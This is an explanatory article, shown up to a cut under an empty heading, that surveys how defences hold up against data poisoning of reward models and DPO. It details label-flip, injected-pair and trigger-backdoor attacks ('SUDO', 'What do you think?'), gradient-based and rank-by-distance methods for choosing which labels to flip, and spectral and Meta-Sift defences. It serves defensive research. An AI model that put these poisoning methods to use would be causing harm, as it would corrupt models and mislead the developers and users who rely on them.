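# How Reliably Poisoning Defences Protect Preference Learning and Reward Models

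## Reward models, preference data and poisoning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives higher scores to outputs that people would like better. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person looks at two outputs, usually answers to the same prompt, and marks the better one. AI companies use reward models to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Developers also use the same method to train simulated robots and recommend products.

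Data poisoning is an attack on training data. Someone who controls a small share of the preference comparisons used to train a reward model can make it give high scores to outputs that people dislike, and any system later trained on those scores inherits the fault. Researchers developed most defences against poisoning for ordinary classification, where each example has a correct answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tried four of these defences on reward models and found none consistently effective.

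### Preference pairs

A preference pair is two outputs plus a label marking which is preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected pairs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts gave at least roughly 200,000 pairs.

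Other datasets are collected with less control. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset used in many poisoning experiments, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. Stanford Human Preferences, also public, takes its labels from Reddit votes. Developers often reuse such public data because new labels are expensive. Some collect upvotes and downvotes from their own users, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user with no special access can plant false facts in a model trained on those votes. In most of these cases, the developer knows little about who made a given label or why.

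The outputs need not be text. Wu and colleagues also compare segments of simulated robot movement and Atari play, as well as Amazon product reviews.

### Fitting the reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score and that people tend to choose the output with the higher score, though not every time. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

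$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Adding 100 to both changes nothing.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which the label names $y_w$ as the winner and $y_l$ as the loser, the loss is

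$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the training procedure adjusts the model to bring down the average of this number over all pairs.

A half-trained reward model might score two answers to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" It gives 2.0 to an answer that recommends cold water and salt, and 0.5 to one that recommends a hot iron. The gap is 1.5, so the model's probability that a person prefers the salt answer is $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, about 0.20. If someone has reversed the label, the recorded preference has a probability of only 0.18 and the loss is 1.70.

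The reversed label also affects the model more strongly than the honest one. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −0.18 for the honest label and +0.82 for the reversed one, so the reversed label narrows the gap more than four times as strongly as the honest label widens it. This partly explains why a few bad labels can do a lot of damage. Once a model has learned a comparison well, further honest labels hardly change it, but a reversed label still has nearly its maximum effect.

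Those two slopes differ by exactly 1, whatever the scores are. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the same regularity in a related training method to calculate, before training, which pairs would do the most harm if someone reversed them.

### From scores to a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the human judge. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good example answers, then fits the reward model, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The last step maximises

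$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the version from before this step, and the KL term measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The usual algorithm for the job is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A simpler alternative is best-of-N, in which the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the developer fine-tunes on the picks. Under either method, an output that the reward model overrates becomes something for the language model to aim at.

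Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best language model for a reward $r$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the language model itself:

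$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model alone:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

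It has the same mathematical form as the reward-model loss, and a false label has the same kind of effect. But the label damages the language model directly, so there is no reward model to inspect.

Some newer training methods avoid the problem by not using preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes GRPO from its attacks because this reinforcement-learning method can take its rewards from fixed rules instead.

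### Three kinds of poisoning

A **label flip** reverses the label on an existing pair without changing the text of either answer. In the wine-stain example, the annotator marks the hot iron as better. Wu and colleagues' attacker can only flip labels, up to an attack budget of B. They have in mind dishonest or bribed annotators, fake accounts, and malware that submits answers on a user's behalf. The attacker flips labels either to raise a particular output's score relative to others (a promotion attack) or to lower it (a demotion attack).

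An **injected pair** is a new comparison that the attacker writes and adds to the data. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite good answers so that they praised or criticised a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer. Many of its injected pairs marked a rewritten answer as better than one that annotators had originally rejected. In the wine-stain case, the attacker might add a sensible answer that also praises Coca Cola as a stain remover, and mark it as better than the hot iron. An honest judge could well agree with that label, so a search for wrong labels may miss the pair.

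A **backdoor** is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) appended "What do you think?" to a small share of prompts and revised the preferred answers to those prompts to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla. After training, some models mentioned that name when the prompt contained the phrase and behaved almost normally otherwise. Rando and Tramèr used the word "SUDO" as a trigger for harmful answers that the model would otherwise avoid.

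These categories overlap because "backdoor" describes when the bad behaviour appears, while "flip" and "injection" describe what the attacker did to the data. Rando and Tramèr made their backdoor by adding the trigger to existing prompts and flipping the labels, as did Sanderson and colleagues. The distinction still matters for defence because a trigger is a regularity that a defender can hope to find, which a plain label flip doesn't have.

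### Why checking the labels is hard

In most classification tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a cat, a second person can confirm that a label is wrong, but preferences have no such standard. Ouyang and colleagues report that their trained annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found about 73% agreement between their annotators and the researchers, and the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons.

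Suppose an attacker flips 10 labels in 1,000, and the developer has a second person relabel every pair and flags each disagreement. If annotators agree 73% of the time, this would flag about 7 of the 10 false labels and about 267 honest ones, so fewer than 3 in 100 flags would point to an attack. Deleting every flagged pair would discard more than a quarter of the data, much of it from people with legitimate minority tastes.

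Most of the disagreement seems to be a matter of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these divided pairs, answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while outright errors in an answer contributed to only 14% and 24%. They also found that standard reward models score divided pairs about as decisively as pairs on which everyone agrees. A label that contradicts a confident reward model is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

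Collecting more labels per pair helps somewhat. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label from three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Those annotators were honest, though, and an attacker can choose which labels to flip. In one of their attacks, Fu and colleagues preferred to flip pairs whose two answers were close in overall quality, because a reversed label looks least odd there.

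Random disagreement is also much less dangerous than an attack that changes the same number of labels. Honest mistakes partly cancel out because they point in many directions, while an attacker flips labels to push the reward model in one direction. A training method that works despite 10% random error may fail when an attacker carefully chooses 1% of the labels to flip.

### Measuring attacks and defences

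The **poisoning rate** is the share of training pairs that the attacker has changed or added. It depends on which training data is counted. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to Stanford Human Preferences. These pairs made up 1% of the preference data, but the poisoned answers in them made up 5.1% of the examples in the earlier fine-tuning step. A small group can poison a few per cent of a dataset. Wu and colleagues cite a safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, where four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of the data.

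The **attack success rate** is how often an attack achieves its goal, but experiments define it differently, so a figure of 60% in one does not mean the same as 60% in another. For a promotion attack, Wu and colleagues express the goal as the probability that the target output scores at least as high as another output drawn at random. Sanderson and colleagues measure the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce a harmful answer. Fu and colleagues subtract the chosen name's frequency in a clean model from its frequency when the trigger is present.

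Measured attack success also depends on which stage of the pipeline is tested. Rando and Tramèr cut their reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present by poisoning 0.5% of the data, but they needed to poison about 5% for the backdoor to survive into the final chat model. Sanderson and colleagues had no meaningful success in the final model when they poisoned only the reward model, even at 5%. A successful attack on a reward model is therefore an early warning, but the harm to users may be smaller than the reward model results suggest.

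**Stealth** means that the attack barely lowers accuracy on clean test data, where accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. A targeted attack affects few of those pairs, so average accuracy hardly changes. On HH-RLHF, Baumgärtner and colleagues measured 71.8% for the clean reward model and an average of 71.8% for the poisoned ones. Rando and Tramèr's reward models kept their clean accuracy even with 10% of the data poisoned. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than 10% need not arouse suspicion, because developers can attribute it to disagreement among annotators. That is generous to the attacker, but a normal test score is still no evidence that the data are clean.

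A defence **consistently mitigates** poisoning if it greatly reduces attack success across domains, types of attack and poisoning rates without losing too much accuracy. A single good result doesn't establish this and can easily mislead. In Fu and colleagues' results, with 3% of the data poisoned and no defence, the attack on the model Llama-3-8b scored 86% when the name was Trump and under 6% when it was Tesla. A useless defence would look excellent if someone tested it only on Tesla and reported only the final figure. A defence that reduces attack success from 90% to 60% also falls short of the definition, because the attack still succeeds more often than it fails.

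Yang and colleagues divide the difference between a defended model and one trained normally on clean data into the bias that the defence introduces even without an attack and the effect of the attack that gets past it. Deleting half the data might reduce the attack's effect and still leave a worse model. A clean reward model on HH-RLHF gets about 72% of pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing, so a defence that lowers accuracy by five points removes more than a fifth of the model's advantage over chance.

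## The central experiment: attacks on reward models in four domains

Wu and colleagues posted their study in February 2024, revised it that October, and later published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer-security conference. The US National Science Foundation's record of the paper lists no correction, and the main success rates are the same in both versions. The revision added two tests relevant to how dangerous the attacks are in practice. In one, the researchers trained a language model on the poisoned rewards, and in the other, the attacker could see only part of the data.

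### The attacker's task

An attacker who can only flip labels, up to the budget B, is weaker than one who can write new pairs. Such an attacker is also more plausible, because annotators usually choose the label but don't write the answers. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) call label flipping "arguably the most realistic scenario" for poisoning preference data.

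To choose targets, Wu and colleagues first trained a reward model on clean data. Their promotion attacks target the output that this model scores lowest, and their demotion attacks target the one it scores highest. These are the hardest targets in the dataset, because promoting a mediocre output would require a smaller change in its score.

The success rate of a promotion attack is the share of other outputs that the target output matches or beats. It is close to zero before the attack because the target starts at the bottom of the ranking. At 100%, nothing in the comparison sample scores higher than the target. Even a success rate of 50% means that the reward model now ranks the worst output in the dataset at about the middle.

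The attacker has to estimate this share from a sample of outputs. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate is reliable, to within a margin $\varepsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\gamma$, if the number of sampled outputs exceeds

$$\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the set of functions that the reward model can represent. The bound is very loose. With $d = 10$, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it asks for about 700,000 outputs, while the training sets for the robot tasks below contain at most 2,500. The theorem makes the approach respectable in principle, but the evidence that the attacks work comes from the experiments.

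### Choosing which labels to flip

Most labels are of little use to the attacker, and the useful ones are hard to find. The attacker cannot test every combination, because there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to pick 12 pairs out of 1,250, and each test requires training a new reward model. Wu and colleagues instead use two families of shortcuts.

The gradient-based attacks treat each label as a number that can change gradually. For a promotion attack, the quantity to increase is the target's score minus the average score of the sampled outputs:

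$$U = R_\theta(c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_\theta(x_i),$$

where $R_\theta$ is the reward model with parameters $\theta$, $c$ is the target and the $x_i$ are the $N$ sampled outputs. The attacker needs to know how a small change to one label would affect $U$. The label affects the trained parameters, and the parameters affect the scores. Training stops where the slope of the loss is zero, so if a label moves slightly, the parameters must also move to bring the slope back to zero. This gives

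$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{d(\nabla_\theta L)}{d\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the list of label changes, $L$ is the training loss and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The attacker shifts the labels in the direction that raises $U$, then flips the B labels with the largest shifts. A neural network starts training from random parameters that the attacker doesn't know, so the researchers repeat the calculation from several random starting points and average the results.

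This method is impractical for large models. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need a matrix of about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Even on the much smaller Atari networks, an approximation that avoids inverting the matrix took about 12 hours for a single attack. Compressing each image to 20 numbers and attacking a small stand-in network worked better. The researchers ran no gradient-based attacks for the language model.

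Rank-by-distance attacks are much simpler. For a promotion attack, the attacker measures how closely the losing output in each pair resembles the target, then flips the B pairs with the closest losers. Suppose the target is an answer that recommends a hot iron for a wine stain. The attacker finds other pairs in which the losing answer recommends heat, and marks that answer as the winner. The reward model then learns to score such answers higher, which also raises the target's score. A demotion attack flips the pairs whose winners most resemble the target.

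The attacker can measure resemblance by the distance between the inputs themselves, the distance between the clean reward model's internal representations of them, or the gap between their clean scores. The first method needs no information about the reward model. A dishonest annotator could approximate it by eye, reversing the label whenever the losing answer looks like the one they want to promote.

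### The four domains

The language-model experiment uses PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset of about 30,000 question-answer pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu and colleagues used only the harmlessness labels. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to follow instructions, then built the reward model from it.

The robot control experiments use three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a jointed arm called Reacher, a one-legged robot called Hopper and a two-legged one called Walker2D. Each output is a 30-step clip of random movement. The simulator gives each clip a reward, and the clip with the higher reward in each pair is labelled as preferred. Each task has 1,250 training pairs and a small neural network as its reward model. The Atari experiments use clips from Pong, Breakout and Qbert, and their reward model takes images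 as input instead of a short list of measurements.

The last dataset consists of Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers paired reviews and marked the one with the higher star rating as preferred, which gave 4,500 training pairs and 500 test pairs. They trained a linear reward model and a neural network reward model on the training pairs. With clean data, the neural network got 92.3% of test pairs right and the linear model 91.5%.

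The preference labels in the MuJoCo and Amazon data come from a simulator and star ratings, not from people comparing two outputs, so these datasets contain little of the disagreement found in ordinary preference data. The clean Amazon models are correct about 92% of the time, compared with about 72% for a clean reward model on HH-RLHF. Flipped labels should stand out more in such consistent data, which probably makes these domains easier to defend than a real annotation project.

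Wu and colleagues ran each experiment five times with freshly collected data and averaged the results, except for the language model experiment, which they ran once. In the revised paper they attribute the single run to computational demands, but in the first version they attributed it to the availability of the dataset. The language model result, the most striking in the study, therefore has no estimate of how much it would vary from run to run.

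### Success without a defence

The table gives the success rates of the best attacks against undefended reward models. The MuJoCo and Atari rows are for promotion attacks. On the language model and the Amazon neural network, promotion and demotion attacks both reached 100% success at the poisoning rates shown.

| Domain | Labels flipped | Success rate | More effective family |
|---|---:|---:|---|
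| Language model (LLaMA-7B) | 0.3% | 100% | Only rank-by-distance tried |
| MuJoCo: Hopper | 5% | Over 60% | About equal |
| MuJoCo: Hopper | 10% | About 90% | Gradient-based |
| MuJoCo: Reacher and Walker2D | 10% | Just over 50% | Gradient-based |
| Atari | 5% | Nearly 50% | About equal |
| Amazon: neural network | 1% | 60–70% | Rank-by-distance |
| Amazon: neural network | 5% | 100% | Rank-by-distance |
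| Amazon: linear model | 10% | 100% | Gradient-based, by a small margin |

The percentages overstate the differences between the domains because the datasets vary so much in size. Flipping 0.3% of the language model's 30,000 labels means about 90 flips, while the Hopper attack at 10% used 125 and the Amazon attack at 5% used 225. The language model was still the easiest to attack, but all three attacks needed roughly one or two hundred false labels.

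In MuJoCo, demotion was generally easier than promotion. On Hopper, a rank-by-distance demotion attack came close to 100% success with only 1% of the labels flipped, or about a dozen labels. A developer who tested Hopper only against promotion attacks would conclude that serious damage takes ten times as much poisoning.

These results depend on the attacker choosing carefully which labels to flip. In the first version of the paper, the researchers also flipped randomly selected labels in the MuJoCo data for comparison, and the reward models were quite robust to this. The same number of flips did far more damage when the attacker chose them.

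No single method of choosing which labels to flip was best everywhere. Gradient-based attacks were strongest in MuJoCo, although rank-by-distance attacks matched them when the attacker could flip only 1–5% of the labels. On Atari, the two did about equally well at promotion, and rank-by-distance did better in nearly all the demotion tests. Among the gradient-based attacks, starting the gradient calculation from an already trained network, instead of from several random starting points, gave a success rate near zero in MuJoCo but worked best against the linear Amazon model. Wu and colleagues suggest that this attack failed in MuJoCo because it was fragile when the victim's network started from different random parameters. A linear model is much less sensitive to its starting point, which would explain why the attack worked on Amazon.

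This variation means the success rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. If the best of several rough methods changes from game to game, there is little reason to think any of them is the best possible.

The attacker didn't need to know the reward model's exact design, either. In MuJoCo, attacks computed on a network with a middle layer half as wide worked about as well as attacks computed on the true design. Results were also similar when the attacker tried to promote or demote five outputs at once.

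In the Amazon comparison, a developer choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the more vulnerable model. The neural network's clean accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than the linear model's, but the attack needed only half as much poisoning to reach 100% success against it. The neural network fitted all of its clean training pairs, while the linear model fitted 92.3%. A model that can fit everything can probably also fit the false labels, whereas a linear model has to trade off a false label against the honest labels on similar reviews.

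The attacks were also hard to detect from test accuracy. Wu and colleagues report minimal loss of accuracy for the language model and only small losses on Amazon, even though none of their methods is designed to preserve accuracy. The effect in MuJoCo was limited too, particularly when the attacker flipped 1–5% of the labels. The 90% success rate on Hopper required flipping 10% of the labels, so that attack may be somewhat easier to notice than the others.

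### Why the language model was the easiest to attack

The attack on the largest model succeeded with the smallest share of false labels, even though that model also had the most data. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF-30K draws its comparisons from a fairly limited set of prompts and answers, so the same answer often appears in many pairs.

If a harmful answer appears in 20 pairs and loses every time, an attacker can give it 20 wins and no losses by flipping those pairs, which are less than 0.07% of the dataset. No correctly labelled comparison of that answer then remains to lower its score. Flipping pairs that contain near-copies of it strengthens the effect. In Hopper, by contrast, the clips come from random movement, so the exact target is unlikely to appear again. The attacker has to raise its score indirectly, by flipping comparisons between clips that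 resemble it.

The explanation is plausible and fits the success of such a simple attack, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it directly, for example by removing the repeated answers and attacking again. It also can't fully explain vulnerability, since the demotion attack on Hopper succeeded with a dozen flips and no comparable repetition.

Kusaka and colleagues offer a more general account, in which the data can be redundant even when no answer appears twice. They study a reward model that turns each answer into a fixed list of numerical features and computes a weighted sum of them. For pair $i$, let $\phi_i$ be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the label favours the first. For such a model, the labels affect the result of training only through the total

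$$\sum_i p_i\,\phi_i.$$

Two sets of labels that give the same total therefore produce the same reward model, so the attacker can use whichever needs fewer flips. If one pair's feature difference is twice as large as that of each of two other pairs and in the same direction, flipping that one pair has the same effect as flipping the other two. When a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, the attacker has many such substitutions to choose from.

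Kusaka and colleagues turn this into a procedure that takes an existing label-flipping attack and looks for one that has the same effect with fewer flips. In their experiments it cut the number of flips significantly, especially when the model had few features relative to the size of the dataset. The poisoning rates in the table may therefore overstate what a careful attacker needs. But their mathematics assumes that the attacker can adjust label probabilities smoothly, as if each pair had many annotators, so the reduction may be smaller in a real dataset with one label per pair.

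The theory also suggests that a reward model with more features should be harder to poison, provided the features stay fixed during training. That doesn't contradict the Amazon result, because a neural network changes its features as it learns. For such models, Kusaka and colleagues show that the attacker's minimum cost is no higher than if the features had been fixed from the start at the values the attacker prefers. However, this result counts an attack as successful if training could reach the target, even if it might not.

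### From the reward model to the final language model

In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues ran RLHF with their poisoned reward models and measured how often the resulting language model chose the target answer to a prompt. This time they picked the target at random instead of taking the lowest-scoring answer. Without poisoning, the language model chose the target less than 1% of the time.

| Labels flipped | Target chosen after RLHF |
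|---:|---:|
| 1% | 93% |
| 3% | 93.5% |
| 5% | 99% |

The attack lost some strength between the reward model and the model trained with it, since 0.3% poisoning had been enough for complete success against the reward model. It was still very effective, and much more so than the results of Rando and Tramèr or of Sanderson and colleagues would suggest. Most of the difference probably comes from the attackers' goals. Those researchers wanted a trigger to produce harmful answers to many different prompts, including new ones, whereas Wu and colleagues wanted one particular answer to win, which lets an attacker concentrate every false label on it. Their figures show that a poisoned reward model can pass on a specific preference, but they don't establish that 1% poisoning would make a chatbot harmful in general.

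### How much of the data the attacker needs to see

In most of the experiments, the attacker can look through the entire dataset and flip whichever labels are most useful. This is a large advantage that an attacker would not get by working as an annotator or putting malware on a few users' devices. In the revised paper's other new test, the attacker sees and can alter only a subset of the MuJoCo or Atari pairs. Promotion attacks became less successful as the subset shrank, but Wu and colleagues describe the decline as relatively slow.

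The limit matters most when the subset is barely larger than the attack budget. An annotator who labels 5% of the pairs can flip 5% of the dataset only by reversing every label they give. They then can't choose which pairs to flip, so the attack becomes much like the random flipping that had little effect in the first version of the paper.

Wu and colleagues did not repeat this test on the language model, where it would have been most informative. If a harmful answer appears in 20 pairs assigned to annotators at random, someone who labels 5% of the data will see about one of them. The other 19 honest labels will still count against the answer. To succeed completely with 0.3% of the labels, an attacker therefore seems to need access across the dataset, either through many coordinated accounts or by editing the finished file.

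## How the four tested defences work

Wu and colleagues took all four defences from work on other problems. Spectral outlier removal comes from research on backdoors in image classifiers, Meta-Sift from research on poisoned image datasets more broadly, and loss outlier removal from regression and anomaly detection. ALIBI was designed to keep training labels private, and its designers did not test it against poisoning.

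ALIBI keeps every training pair but weakens the influence of its label. With the other three defences, the developer deletes suspicious pairs and trains the reward model on the rest.

### Spectral outlier removal

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied a simple backdoor. An attacker takes pictures of aeroplanes, changes a pixel or adds a small shape to each one, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The trained network then classifies most aeroplanes with that mark as birds, but classifies unmarked pictures normally.

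The mark alone is enough to predict the label, so it comes to have a strong effect on the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that a late layer computes for each image. In this representation, the marked aeroplanes lie apart from the real birds, although the raw pictures don't form separate groups. The defence uses this separation:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
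2. Take all the images with one label and record the representation $R(x_i)$ of each.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, $\bar R$.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
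6. Delete the images with the highest scores, repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, and train a new network from scratch.

To decide how many images to delete, Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. They delete 1.5 times that limit from each label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With a limit of 250 and ten labels, the defender deletes 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned.

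The top singular vector can point towards the poison because a small group far from everything else stretches the data along the line between the two groups. Tran and colleagues prove when this is enough. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, $p$ the poisoned share, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

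$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{p},$$

then some cut-off along $v$ leaves less than a share $p$ of each group on the wrong side. The required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 0.3%, the rate that was enough to break Wu and colleagues' language-model rewards, about 45σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the defence may also work at shorter distances, only without a guarantee.

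The defence worked very well on the attacks Tran and colleagues designed it for. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and added 250 or 500 marked images to one class. In most of their examples, the undefended network misclassified about 90% or more of the marked test images. After deletion and retraining, the network usually misclassified them at a rate within about one percentage point of a network trained on clean data, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The defence also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one varied class called "pets".

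The deletion step was least complete against a weak attack, in which 250 marked aeroplanes fooled the network only 74% of the time. It missed 57 of them, although retraining still reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. This fits the explanation, since a mark that the network has only partly learned also affects its representation less.

The defence detects little poison when poisoned and clean examples have similar representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack without the visible marks and false labels that Tran and colleagues used. The researchers told the defender which class was poisoned. Of that class's 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the researchers flagged 135. For most of the class pairs they tested, none of the flagged images were poisoned.

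Label flips without a trigger can be just as hard to find. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) relabelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 cats as dogs and used spectral scores to pick the 100 "dogs" least likely to be poisoned. About 17 of the 100 were cats, the same as with random picking. When they flipped 20% of all labels at random, the same scores cut the share of false labels among the chosen images to about a fifth of the chance level. The targeted flips were much harder to detect than the random ones, and an attacker who wants to promote a particular output also makes targeted flips.

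Preference data also needs a different format because its labels don't sort examples into classes like "bird" and "cat". Wu and colleagues treated all the pairs as a single group. They put the winning output first in each pair, joined the features of the two outputs into one list, and looked for outliers among these lists. In the CIFAR-10 attack, 250 poisoned images were about 0.5% of the dataset but about 5% of the images with the target label, which made them easier to find. Poisoned pairs that make up 0.3% of a preference dataset are still only 0.3% of the single group.

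In this format, flipping a label swaps the two halves of the list. Swapped pairs form a distinct group only if the features capture a consistent difference between winners and losers. Rank-by-distance attacks add another pattern, because the false winners all resemble the target, but it may be small compared with the ordinary variation in the data.

For text, Wu and colleagues also took the features from an embedding of the input (a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text) rather than from a layer trained on the preference labels. Tran and colleagues had found that their method failed on raw images because no training had amplified the backdoor. A text embedding is much more informative than raw pixels, but the false labels don't affect it, so the adapted defence lacks the amplification that made the original one work.

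### Meta-Sift

Meta-Sift, designed by Zeng and colleagues, extracts a small set of clean examples from a dataset that may contain poison, for other defences to use. Many defences need a small set that the developer knows to be clean, and they can fail if even a little poison gets into it. One detector found 99.95% of poisoned images when its 100 reference images were all clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

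It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will predict poisoned data badly. The defender looks for a set $K$ of examples to keep, such that a model trained on $K$ has the largest possible loss on everything else:

$$\max_{K} \sum_{i \notin K} L(\theta_K, z_i), \qquad \theta_K = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{j \in K} L(\theta, z_j),$$

where $z_i$ is an example with its label, $L$ is the loss and $\theta_K$ is the model trained on $K$. The set $K$ must contain at least half of the data. Zeng and colleagues assume that poison is a minority, because otherwise the same search could just as well keep the poison and reject the clean examples.

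An exact search would mean training a model on every possible $K$. Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 instead of either keeping or rejecting it. A small second network computes this weight from the example's loss, so the defender adjusts that network's parameters instead of a separate weight for each of 50,000 images.

The procedure has two stages. To train one "Sifter", which consists of a classifier and its weighting network, the defender does the following:

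1. Train the classifier on all the data for one pass, with equal weights.
2. Take a batch of examples and make a trial update to the classifier using the current weights.
3. Measure the updated classifier's loss on the batch, counting the low-weight examples most, and adjust the weighting network to increase this loss.
4. Update the classifier properly with the new weights, and repeat from step 2 until the defender has used every example once.

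In the second stage, the defender trains several Sifters from different random starting points. Each Sifter assigns weights to the images in a copy of the dataset, after the defender has randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred them. The defender then averages each image's weights and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class. Clean images tend to keep high weights when slightly altered, while the weights of poisoned ones vary more.

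In image classification tests, Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under 12 attack settings, including random and targeted label flips, and none of the selected images were poisoned. In one test on traffic signs, they used the selected images as reference images for an existing method of removing backdoors. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 16%, whereas it fell only to 63% when the reference images were a random sample of the poisoned data.

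Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Meta-Sift worked and altered the poisoned images so that they would receive higher weights. The 1,000 images it selected still contained no poison. These attackers altered images, though, whereas an attacker on preference data could instead choose pairs whose reversed labels look plausible.

Meta-Sift's main limitation is the size of the clean set it can select. Across datasets and attacks, it could confidently select only about 5% of the data, which Zeng and colleagues consider too little to train a good model on directly. For traffic signs with targeted label flips, the limit was about 10%. Wu and colleagues instead removed the examples Meta-Sift identified as outliers and trained the reward model on the rest. They had little choice, since keeping only 5% would have left about 62 of the 1,250 pairs in each robot task. But Meta-Sift's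 original tests don't show that a much larger set would also be clean.

A second difficulty is that honest preference labels can also be hard to predict. Human experts who checked CIFAR-10 images for Zeng and colleagues caught about 92% of the flipped labels, but preferences have no comparable correct answer to check against. Meta-Sift may therefore discard minority opinions along with the poisoned labels, or keep false labels that agree with the majority.

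The method also needs a lot of computation for large models because it trains repeatedly. Each Sifter goes through the data twice, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used five Sifters, or ten passes in total. Step 3 adds computation to each pass because the defender must calculate how a change in the weights would alter the trial update, and how that would in turn alter the loss. For small image networks, the five Sifters still took only about 500 seconds in total, compared with 5,411 seconds to train the full classifier for 200 passes. But a developer who trains a large reward model for a single pass would need at least ten times as much computation for sifting as for training. Zeng and colleagues also warn of high memory use. Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of their language-model experiment because they considered it impractical.

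### Loss outlier removal

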